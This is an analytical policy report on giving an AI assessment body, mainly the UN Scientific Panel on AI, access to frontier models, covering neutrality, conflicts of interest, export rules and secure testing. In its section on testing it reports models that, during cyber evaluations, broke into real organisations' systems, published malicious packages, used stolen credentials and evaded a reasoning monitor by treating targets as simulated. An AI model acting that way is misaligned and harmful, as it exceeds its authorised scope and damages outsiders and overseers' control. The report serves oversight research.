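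A willing developer may still need its government's permission. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own non-American employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came three days after the models' release. It followed a report, which Anthropic disputed, that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards and worked with federal agencies (Abdulla, 2026, *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*). OpenAI had meanwhile limited its own latest model to approved partners at the government's request.

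If the UN Panel had been testing Fable 5 when the order arrived, 38 of its 40 members would have lost access immediately because they come from outside the United States. Read literally, the order would also have cut off the British government's testers. It lasted only a few weeks, but that is a long time for a body that works as fast as the Panel. The US government would also be most likely to repeat such an order for the models that most need an outside check.

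The Trump administration is also hostile to a UN role in AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). That same month the General Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The Panel assesses AI and does not govern it, but the American vote suggests that this distinction did little to reassure Washington.

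The United States has accepted some international statements and some outside testing. It signed the non-binding declaration from the Delhi summit after refusing to sign the one from the previous summit in Paris. President Trump also supported the use of outside evaluators in the White House accord. The administration seems comfortable with outside scrutiny that companies arrange themselves, but less comfortable when the UN might be involved. An American developer that opened a model to the UN Panel would therefore risk annoying a government that had recently shut down another company's best products at short notice.

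China's vote for the Panel's members does not show that its government would let foreign scientists inspect a Chinese company's internal systems. That question comes up less often because several leading Chinese developers release their models' weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran in 2025 with no company involvement. An assessment body, or an evaluator working for it, could do the same without asking the companies or the Chinese government.

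Outsiders can examine the weights of many Chinese models but need permission to examine those of the leading American ones. An assessment body that relied on freely available material might therefore produce more detailed findings about Chinese models. It would still need the Chinese companies' consent, and probably their government's, to see training records, usage data or unreleased models.

Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the two governments have begun to deal with each other directly and are setting up a hotline on AI. A hotline could help contain a cross-border incident, but it would help an assessment body only if one of the governments chose to pass on what it learned, and both may well prefer to keep sensitive findings between themselves.

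### What Bridgetown added

António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Guterres asked states there to develop, within a year, a shared framework for managing AI risks. It would include independent testing of advanced models and the reporting of serious incidents across borders.

The proposal would mostly build up national testers. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said beforehand that the framework was a structure to help countries build their own safety infrastructure, not a treaty or regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Guterres spoke of making countries' assessments comparable and strengthening their capacity to test AI in local conditions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace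 safeguards* (2026). If this works, the UN Panel could have many more independent results to read, including some in languages that American developers rarely test. But a national institute in a small country would still have to persuade a developer to let it test anything beyond the public product.

There is some support for going further. Gill pointed to a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models, which 32 states and the European Commission have signed. Seventeen states and 10 AI developers have backed another call, from a summit hosted by the French president. So developers will sign an international appeal, although doing so commits them to far less than giving outsiders access to an unreleased model.

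The summit's closing declaration was a political appeal with no firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The newspaper also cited an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan recalled that neither country had backed earlier central initiatives on AI safety. Guterres leaves office in December, so his successor will have to persuade the two governments whose companies build most of the models.

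## Would access make the assessments more or less neutral?

Access would let an assessment body check companies' claims, but companies could also influence the body by threatening to withdraw that access. Whether access makes the body more neutral depends partly on whether neutrality means independence from the companies it writes about, independence from the governments that created it, or even-handedness between companies or countries. A body can achieve any one of these without the others. For example, if OpenAI opened its records to the UN Panel and Google did not, the Panel might resist all pressure from both companies and still publish ten pages on OpenAI's failures and one on Google's.

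Access would probably make the assessments less reliant on company claims but more uneven between companies. It would do very little to address critics' complaints about the UN Panel so far, which mostly concern its money, members and choice of subjects.

### Complaints about the UN Panel's independence

A week after the Panel's July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out how little it disclosed about funding. It named four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. It did not give the amounts, the conditions, or the split between money and help in kind, and it included no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture, meaning control by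 an outside interest. (Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is hardly hostile to the idea.)

Those missing details would matter more if the Panel gained access to models. A company that gave members free use of a restricted model would be contributing in kind. The General Assembly wants voluntary contributions to be public, but a disclosure as brief as the July report's would list the company's name without giving the value of the gift or the terms attached. The Panel may also find it hard to turn down offers. At the July briefing, António Guterres complained that member states do not always pay their UN contributions in full and on time, according to the UN transcript.

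Ahmed (2026) alleged in a September Byline Times investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", but neither a UN statement nor a second news outlet appears to have confirmed this. The quoted word could come from an admission that donors had compromised the Panel or from a routine remark that members must declare conflicts, so the reported acknowledgement is weak evidence without confirmation.

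In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke counted four of the Panel's 40 members with primary positions at big American technology firms. He doubted that the Panel could keep its experts free of industry influence, although governments widely agreed during the negotiations that it should. The list of members at the front of the July report gives their countries but not their employers. It shows that Joëlle Barral comes from France, for example, but not that she is an executive at Google DeepMind.

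The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that when a journalist at a Panel event in September asked Barral about recent warnings that AI could kill everyone, she answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio also called for a calmer discussion at the event. Neither works for a frontier developer, and Bengio has done as much as anyone to publicise the severe risks, so the view is not confined to the industry, though a suspicious listener could take Barral's answer as the industry's line. A member's employer is a reason to check her claims more carefully, but it is a poor guide to whether they are wrong.

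A different difficulty is that Bengio leads both the Safety Report and the Panel. He also founded Mila, which helps to run the Safety Report's secretariat, and several members of Mila's community contributed to the Panel's July report. None of this ties him to a frontier developer, but the two bodies probably share some judgements.

Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer kinds of AI, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. In July he said that developers could choose methods that put honesty first, though these might be less profitable, and in September he said that the Hugging Face incident raised serious questions about how companies train AI agents. Scientists commonly have such an intellectual stake, and METR's findings about the incident do not depend on Bengio's stake. But a developer could reasonably hesitate to show an unreleased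 model to the co-president of another organisation that builds AI.

Critics have also questioned how the Panel chooses its subjects. Tucker and colleagues thought that it put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms existing systems already cause, and that this reflected the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argued that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political choice, however carefully the Panel then weighs the evidence. Access could make this imbalance worse, because a body that can run tests would naturally spend its time on questions that tests can answer. Testers know how to measure whether a model can break into a computer network, but not whether it is slowly eroding a small language.

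### The Panel's answer

The Panel claims full discretion over its report, and the United Nations' *FAQ* attributes the Panel's impartiality largely to its members' duty to disclose their interests. The members have presumably made these disclosures, and the complaint is that outsiders can't read them.

Ressa offered a different defence at the July briefing. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and explained that 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre and away from the most alarming claim. This is a fairly good answer to the charge that a donor or an employer dictated the text, since four members with industry jobs could not write a sentence over the objections of the other 36. However, if everyone has to accept a sentence, four members could keep one out, so the rule that excludes weak claims also excludes true ones that a few people refuse to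 sign.

Tucker and colleagues asked the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to publish what counts as consensus and to print the competing views where there is none. The Panel describes its mandate as documenting disagreements as well as consensus. Publishing competing views would also make it easier to notice if members from industry regularly took the same side.

Access might settle some disagreements between members. A good test might show, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. But Ressa said that scientists from every region had "looked at the same evidence and arrived at the same place", and this would no longer be true if a company let only five members see its results. The other 35 would have to trust their colleagues or refuse to sign.

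### What a developer could do with access

If Panel members were using one of Anthropic's restricted models, Anthropic could end their access the day after the Panel wrote something harsh. Anthropic cannot take back an announcement that the Panel cites, because it has already been published.

A company could influence an assessment without threatening anyone. Members finishing the annual report for May 2027 might have spent the winter testing the company's unreleased model and hope to test its next one for a brief in the autumn. They would have a reason to write "some concerns" instead of "serious failures", and there would be no record of their hesitation. METR's conduct is somewhat reassuring, since it criticised Anthropic's risk report while its own staff had access inside the company. But outsiders can see only the criticisms that an evaluator publishes, and METR may be unusually willing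 to criticise companies that give it access.

A government can also withdraw access. In June, the US Department of Commerce barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. Relying on American models, unlike reading published papers, would therefore give a panel a reason to avoid offending both Washington and the company.

Publication terms are a more visible problem, as METR's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic showed. If the Panel signed a contract that let a company's lawyers delete a paragraph, it could no longer claim full discretion over its report.

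The company would also choose what to show the assessors, as OpenAI did when it set the limits of METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. An assessment based on partial access can mislead governments more than a company announcement does, because governments tend to trust people who have seen inside the company.

Access could also make the UN appear to endorse particular companies. The July report has a disclaimer that its information about particular companies and products does not imply official endorsement by the United Nations, even where the report omits similar products. The disclaimer formally protects the UN, but it would not stop a company from advertising that UN scientists had tested its model, and few customers would look for the disclaimer.

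Uneven access could make the companies that grant it look either worse or better than others. The Panel's September brief was about OpenAI partly because OpenAI had disclosed so much. A developer that had a similar incident and kept quiet would have escaped this attention. Relying on published evidence therefore already puts companies that disclose more at a disadvantage, and uneven access would add to it, since scientists find more faults in models they can examine. But they can also give more reassurance about a model they know well. A reader who compares "we found no sign of deception in 500 tests" with "we were unable to test this model" may trust the first company more, even if both models behave identically.

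### The dependence that already exists

An assessment body that relies only on published material also depends on the companies, as the Panel did when it relied on Anthropic's account of Mythos. A company that controls the published record chooses what scientists see and when, without a contract or any record of what it withheld.

The number of attempts Mythos needed to find the flaw in OpenBSD is currently missing, and most readers will not notice. If the Panel could make formal requests, it could ask Anthropic for the number and, if Anthropic refused, report the refusal.

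This is a strong argument for access, but relying on a company's goodwill does a different kind of damage from relying on its information. Readers can make allowances for a company's claim if the Panel labels it as one, but not for a sentence that the Panel softened to keep its access. Access therefore makes an assessment more neutral only if its writers could manage without it, which depends a good deal on the terms.

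### Which safeguards would help?

An assessment body could offer every developer the same tests, depth of access and publication rules. This would stop a company from trading deeper access for gentler treatment. METR has persuaded four competing companies to take part in one exercise, so equal terms are feasible. But they do not help when a company refuses, and they tend to let the most reluctant company set the limit. If OpenAI offered its session logs and Google offered only reasoning traces, a strict rule would prevent the body from using the logs. The body could instead compare companies only on the tests they all allowed, and report anything extra separately. It could not impose equal terms across countries, because anyone can download the Chinese model Qwen but nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-6 Astra.

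A right to publish, agreed before testing starts, would remove the company's veto over assessors' conclusions. METR's current terms at Anthropic come close to this. The company could still withhold information from the assessors or decline to invite them back, and the right would be less useful if the evidence stayed secret.

The body could also publish a list of what it asked each developer for, what it received, and what the company refused or later withdrew. This would take little work, and it would show readers where the body knows more about some developers than others. It would also make withdrawing access more embarrassing for a company. The list should fit the UN Panel's mandate, because reporting a refusal is not a policy recommendation. Readers would still not know what a company was hiding, though, and a company could agree to every request and then answer slowly. Some refusals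 would have good reasons, such as a government order, so the list should include the company's explanation.

Declarations of interest cover the assessors themselves. Tucker and colleagues described three models. The European Medicines Agency publishes each member's form in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee that reviews confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues preferred the European Medicines Agency's model, together with rules for when members must step aside and a standing committee on conflicts of interest.

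The IPCC's recent experience supports that preference. In March 2026 its committee reported no conflicts of interest among the next assessment's authors. A later Guardian investigation, summarised in National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*, examined the 223 lead authors working on the volume about cutting emissions and identified 20 cases of strong concern. The IPCC had listed one scientist who works for Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, under Imperial College London, where he is an honorary fellow. A job at an oil company does not prove that someone slanted a chapter, but readers could not even ask whether it had influenced the work while the conflict-of-interest forms were confidential.

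Recusal (stepping aside from a decision) is awkward when the industry is this small. A Google employee has an interest in what the Panel writes about both Google and competitors such as OpenAI. A consistent recusal rule would keep her out of every passage on frontier models, the subject she probably knows best.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a neater solution in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, while governments were still negotiating the Panel's design. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report. Nobody with a current job in industry or government, or significant consulting income from either, could join it, but former employees could. Under the committee, four working groups of 15 to 20 people would gather the evidence, and each could include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society. Oweke counted four such people on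 the actual Panel, one in ten of its members. The proposal would have allowed a larger share in a working group, but it would have kept all four from writing the final text.

Morse and colleagues also suggested an industry council, which would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on drafts. They thought companies might share more of what they know if the meetings were regular. The council could add a footnote to the report only if its members were unanimous, so OpenAI could not have used a footnote to dispute a finding about its own model unless its competitors agreed. This rule would protect the report from self-serving objections but would also block some fair corrections.

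Finally, a body could keep its testers and authors apart. Authors without access can't lose it, and they have no results of their own to defend. The Panel's September brief worked roughly this way, with METR investigating and the Panel writing. But the authors are still limited by whatever terms the testers accepted, and the testers may still worry about being invited back. The body's structure also has to keep the two groups separate. Morse and colleagues wanted AISI as vice-chair of the working group on AI capabilities and risks, for its experience and its links to other institutes. AISI tests frontier models, so this would have put it among the people who decide how much its own tests are worth.

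### How much say should governments have?

Most of these safeguards concern companies. Governments are harder to keep at a distance, because a panel needs them to listen. As Oweke described the dilemma, too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, but scientists who work in isolation from governments may produce findings that no government uses. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose guiding role and more say in nominations, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

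Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a council of 40 member states, normally including the leading AI countries, would approve the annual report. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. With all 40 voting, it would take 27 votes to rewrite a finding and 14 to block the whole report. Under these rules, the United States could have objected to a paragraph about Anthropic but could not have removed it alone.

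The General Assembly did not create a council of this kind, so no government can edit the Panel's findings. Access might strengthen the case for such a council, since the US government would perhaps be more willing to let a body examine American models if it had a seat on the council. But it could then use that seat to gather votes against the body's findings.

Splitting the work between two bodies, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, could avoid this bargain. The paper warned that a purely technical process inside the UN could dilute the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from including every country. On that reasoning, the Safety Report should accept the hazards of access before the UN Panel does, because the report's subject depends more on testing and it has less to lose if some governments think it favours the companies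 that gave it access.

The Safety Report would first have to deal with its own link to a government. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the UN Panel's scientists and its secretariat, because the UN digital office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy aims. According to Oweke, member states had not wanted that office to provide the secretariat. The Safety Report needs a firewall at least as much, because AISI, the government body that serves as its secretariat, also tests models.

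## Can access be shared securely with experts from many countries?

Giving outsiders access to a frontier model creates four main dangers. Someone could steal its weights, copy its abilities by collecting its answers, use a version without safeguards to do harm, or reveal a finding that helps others do harm. A fifth danger appeared in 2026, when models that outsiders were testing broke into real organisations' systems.

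### Which access creates which danger?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model anywhere and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot switch the copy off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company came to see Mythos as capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company therefore cut the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Having restricted its own employees' access, Anthropic is unlikely to offer such access to a UN panel.

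A rival can copy a model without access to its weights by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. A few hundred test runs would make a poor training set, and a developer could cap the number of questions. Full reasoning traces are probably more useful to a copier than answers alone.

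A model without safeguards can help anyone who has the login, so a scientist who is careless with it could be as dangerous as a dishonest one. Testers' findings could also leak. If testers find a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen, anyone who reads that prompt in a leaked draft can try it on the public product.

| Access | Theft of weights | Copying through outputs | Misuse | Dangerous findings |
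|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | None | Same as any customer | Same as any customer | Some, mainly ways around safeguards |
| Safeguards off, on the developer's servers | Very low | Higher if testers see full reasoning | High | High |
| Unreleased model, on the developer's servers | Very low | Higher, because rivals cannot yet buy access | Hard to judge before testing | High |
| A copy of the weights | High | Unnecessary, since the thief has the model | High | High |
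| Company records and logs | Low | Low, though they may reveal training methods | Low | High |

Over a billion people use conversational AI each week, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so all 40 of its members could open ordinary accounts with almost no extra risk. An unreleased model is riskier, partly because its developers do not yet know what it can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that this is why developers test models before release.

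### Forty members from 37 countries

The UN Panel has members from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. Governments were uneasy about some of these members even before anyone had proposed giving them access to confidential information. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the Panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

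Members also keep their own jobs, and the United Nations lists the private sector and government among their backgrounds. A member who works for Google and reads OpenAI's training records would still remember what they read when they went back to work, even with the best intentions.

Governments usually control access to sensitive information with security clearances. But each clearance comes from one government, which normally vets its own citizens, and other governments accept it only if they trust the issuer. No existing clearance would be accepted by the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Some members may also be unable to refuse a request from their own government. China's National Intelligence Law, for example, requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Even if every member were trustworthy, a spy could gain access by breaking into any one of their 40 laptops.

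Sharing access securely would be easier for the Safety Report, because its chair picks the writers and could restrict access to a few people from countries that already share intelligence with each other. But anything sensitive in a draft would reach the government officials on the report's advisory panel.

### Export rules

Under the "deemed exports" rule in American export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a model's weights were controlled, letting an Iranian scientist inspect them in San Francisco could count as an export to Iran. The rules do not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign, so an order like the June one on Mythos and Fable 5 would not apply to Panel members with that status.

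The Harvard Law Review essay argues that giving someone access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology, but letting them send prompts probably isn't, because they never see the weights, design or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department's export office (BIS) similarly did not treat remote use of software as an export. The June order took the opposite view. One of Anthropic's customers has challenged the order in court, and Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS may not already have that power.

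A second letter that month exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The department could in principle do the same for an assessment body. However, the partners Anthropic described were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Exempting scientists from 37 countries who answer to no American employer would be a much larger concession.

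In November BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that it had already said it would not enforce. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this also removed the specific control on the weights of advanced models. The replacement deals with chips and servers (BIS, 2026), but it could still affect an assessment body that wanted to run its own tests. For instance, shipping advanced chips to Singapore or Brazil now requires a licence unless an exception applies.

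None of this is a general ban on foreign experts using American models. But the department could send a company another letter at any time, so no developer can promise that a test it agrees to in January will still be legal in March.

### Confidentiality and immunity at the UN

The UN Secretariat has rules for classifying and handling sensitive information, including documents that outsiders supply in confidence. But the Panel's scientists are not Secretariat staff, and the Panel would need its own rules before a company could safely send it anything. Tony Oweke points out in a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, each have a plenary of member states that decides on procedures. The Panel has no such plenary, so its members would probably have to write the rules themselves.

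Panel members may have considerable legal protection. They probably qualify as "experts on missions", people who work for the UN without being its officials, under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. The convention makes these experts' papers inviolable and protects the experts from legal action over what they say, write or do during their mission. A government that has joined the convention should not seize a member's notes on a model, but its hackers could still try to read them.

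The same immunity could worry a developer, because the company might be unable to sue a member who revealed a trade secret in the course of Panel work, even if the member had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The Secretary-General can waive immunity, and has a duty to do so where immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. But the company would have to rely on the Secretary-General's decision, which would come after the secret had been revealed.

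### How inspectors handle secrets

International staff keep secrets in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military and industrial chemical sites. Both employ people from countries that distrust one another.

The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. Its standard safeguards agreement also lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can come back and examine it. An AI company could use the same arrangement for training records. Assessors would read them in the company's office and leave without copies, but could return if a later result contradicted what they had read.

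The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex requires OPCW staff to sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and limits them to the information they need for their work. A state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, and restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. Inspectors can then learn whether a banned chemical is present without learning how the factory makes its other products. The AI equivalent would be a test that reports how often a model helps with a dangerous task without revealing its answers.

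The UN Panel could not adopt either body's system unchanged. Inspectors are employees whom their organisation can train, supervise and dismiss, whereas a Panel member may spend most of the week working for a university or a competing AI developer. States can also reject individual inspectors. If the United States could reject Panel members in the same way, it would be choosing which scientists see the evidence on American models.

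Inspectors also have a narrower job. They check a site against a state's declaration and can share most of the details only with governments. An assessment body has to justify its conclusions publicly, and other scientists can't check its reasoning if it withholds the evidence. Theft is also a different problem, because someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while an inspector who memorises a reactor's layout has only information about it.

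The OPCW's rules give developers one more reason for caution. Under the annex, the organisation is not liable if its staff breach confidentiality, although its Director-General can waive the immunity of staff who commit a serious breach. If a company lost its weights through a UN panel, probably no payment could make up for the loss.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026 several developers learned that an evaluation can harm outsiders even if nobody leaks anything. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It later found a fourth, from January. All four involved environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. They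 were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on.

In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company. The model then used credentials stolen from that company. Anthropic said that neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed the intrusion on its own.

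Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one case the fictional target shared a name with a real company, and Gemini guessed a password. ComplexDiscovery also links Irregular's environments to a separate incident with OpenAI's models, so problems at one testing company affected four of the largest developers.

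Irregular told ETV Bharat that it had fixed all the known issues on its side (*Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). That should prevent this particular mistake, but the models' behaviour was also part of the problem. Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

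AISI, a government institute, also had trouble. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, during the tests in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. OpenAI noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use it, which AISI considered a possible cause.

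### What a body would need to run tests safely

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Internal tests resumed fairly soon, but external tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for several weeks, according to Reuters. By 31 August Anthropic had resumed the external tests under new conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. An assessment body that wanted to do the same work would presumably have to meet these conditions.

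Anthropic now expects testers to cut off the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape the test environment under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They must check that each task has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task tend to look for targets elsewhere. They must state in every prompt what is in scope, and use an automated monitor that watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and ends the run if the model breaks the rules.

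This would be a lot to ask of scientists who meet mostly online. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a tester would need someone on call overnight. The monitors also need checking. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

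The body would also need a plan for handling claims from anyone its tests harmed. If an agent the UN Panel was testing damaged a hospital's records, the hospital would struggle to sue because the UN has immunity from legal process. The 1946 convention requires the UN to offer another way to settle private claims, but a hospital would reasonably want to know how that would work before the test began. A US Senate letter published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. If Congress adopts them, testers in the United States may have to meet legal requirements as well as the developer's own.

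Much research would not need these security measures. A chatbot that translates medical advice into Tigrinya cannot break into a hospital's computers if it has no tools or network access. The danger comes mainly from agents that can run code and reach other computers, particularly when their task is to attack something.

### What do the protections cost the science?

The new conditions can change the results of a test. GPT-6 Astra attacked far less often once AISI's instructions stated what was off limits. A rule that every prompt must set clear limits would therefore make a model look better behaved than it might be with a user who writes careless instructions. Simulating the internet, as AISI did, lets testers leave the instructions vague without endangering anyone, but the model may notice the simulation.

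A supervised room gives the strongest protection against theft. The developer puts the model or its records on a computer with no outside connection and checks what visitors take away. But scientists lose their usual tools and have little time to follow up unexpected results. The UN Panel's members seldom meet in person, and a single long agent test can take most of a day. A room in California would still face the export problem, because the deemed export rule applies inside the United States.

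Members could work from home through a remote secure environment. They would log in to the developer's servers and see the results on a screen, with downloads blocked and every action recorded. This protects the weights well, though a member could still photograph the screen. The recording is also a problem for the science, because the developer would learn which questions the assessors ask and could prepare its next model for them. Having another organisation control the server would reduce that risk, but the developer would have to trust that organisation with its model.

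The assessors could instead send their test to a host, which would run it and return only the totals. This works well for a question with a precise answer, such as how many of 300 runs included an attack, but badly when the scoring is in dispute. For example, someone who received only one of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol might never have known how much the result depended on the way cheating was treated. A host can reduce the problem by also returning a random sample of transcripts with dangerous details removed, but the assessors then have to trust whoever removed the details.

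A developer could give fuller records to a small cleared team than to the full Panel, because five people are easier to vet than 40. The obvious candidates would come from the United States and its allies, since American officials could clear them most easily. Members from China, Iran or much of Africa would then have to take the team's word for what the evidence showed. A team with a wider mix of nationalities would represent the Panel better, but the US government might well refuse to approve it.

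Delayed publication is the best answer to dangerous findings. If testers discover a way around a model's safeguards, the developer needs time to fix it before outsiders read about it. Security researchers commonly allow about 90 days for a software flaw. Without a deadline, a delay can become permanent. Google learned from Irregular about the problem with its tests in late July but confirmed the Gemini incidents only in September, after a newspaper had reported them. ETV Bharat reports that Google saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. An assessment body could insist on a fixed publication date before agreeing to any tests, but developers replace their models so quickly that, after a 90-day wait, its report might describe a model that few people still used.

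## What arrangements lie between reading papers and testing models directly?

An assessment body can get better evidence about frontier models before seeking privileged access to them. It could label published claims more strictly, or invite companies and others to submit evidence. It could also design a test and commission an outside evaluator to run it, or run its own tests on open-weight models. The most ambitious option is to set up a small testing unit of its own with privileged access to closed models.

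To see how these five arrangements differ, suppose that in early January 2027 a developer announces a new agent, available only to a few customers. The developer states in the system card that the agent leaves its authorised scope (the files, accounts and computers its instructions allow it to use) in under 1% of runs. The UN Panel wants to use its May 2027 report, which the United Nations has billed as the Panel's first comprehensive one, to tell governments whether the claim is accurate. If members keep April for drafting and review, they have about 12 weeks to gather evidence.

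The estimates of time, staff and cost below are this report's own. They are rough because neither AI body has tried the more ambitious arrangements.

### Stricter labels on published evidence

The Panel could label its evidence better without anyone else's agreement. For each claim about a frontier model, the member drafting the passage would record who ran the test, how many runs there were, which safeguards were on, and whether anyone outside the company had repeated it. A second member would check the entry against the source. The published report would include a short version, such as "developer-reported, not repeated". If the May report made 60 such claims and each took half an hour, the work would take 30 hours.

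This exercise would quickly show what the system card leaves out. The card may not explain what counts as leaving the scope. An agent that scans a forbidden computer and then backs off has arguably left it, but a company might count only agents that break in. The card may also omit the number of runs. A company that saw three violations in 500 runs could truthfully report a rate of 0.6%, but a model with a true rate of 1.5% would have three or fewer violations in that many runs about 6% of the time.

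The Panel could also compare the claim with outside tests of earlier models. For example, AISI measured its 29.2% figure for GPT-6 Astra on a version without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so the comparison would not show that the new agent was 30 times better behaved.

The Panel could publish all of this, and anyone could check its reading of the system card in an afternoon. Repeating the company's test is harder, because an outsider needs both the company's model and its test, and the test may be internal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

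A label does not improve the evidence behind it. A government deciding whether to let the agent into its tax records would learn that only the developer had tested it, which its officials probably suspected already. But the labels would give the Panel a list of the important claims that nobody has checked. Without that list, the Panel would find it hard to decide what to ask companies for or which tests to commission.

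### A formal call for evidence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could publish its questions and invite answers from developers, evaluators, customers and anyone else with relevant evidence. It moved a little in this direction in July, when it promised "structured consultations" as a next step. It also wanted more sustained dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists, because the existing venues are "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

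Morse and colleagues wanted a civil society council alongside their industry council, and wanted conversations with both to begin early in drafting, while new information could still change the text. A written call for information would be easier to organise than two councils and would leave a better record of who provided what.

A call might stay open for six weeks. Respondents would mark each document as public or confidential and give a reason for any secrecy. The secretariat would log every submission, since the United Nations says it can give the Panel substantive support on request. Two or three members without a stake in the industry, which excludes Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, would then read the confidential documents and write a public summary. The submitting company could check the summary for trade secrets but could not edit its conclusions.

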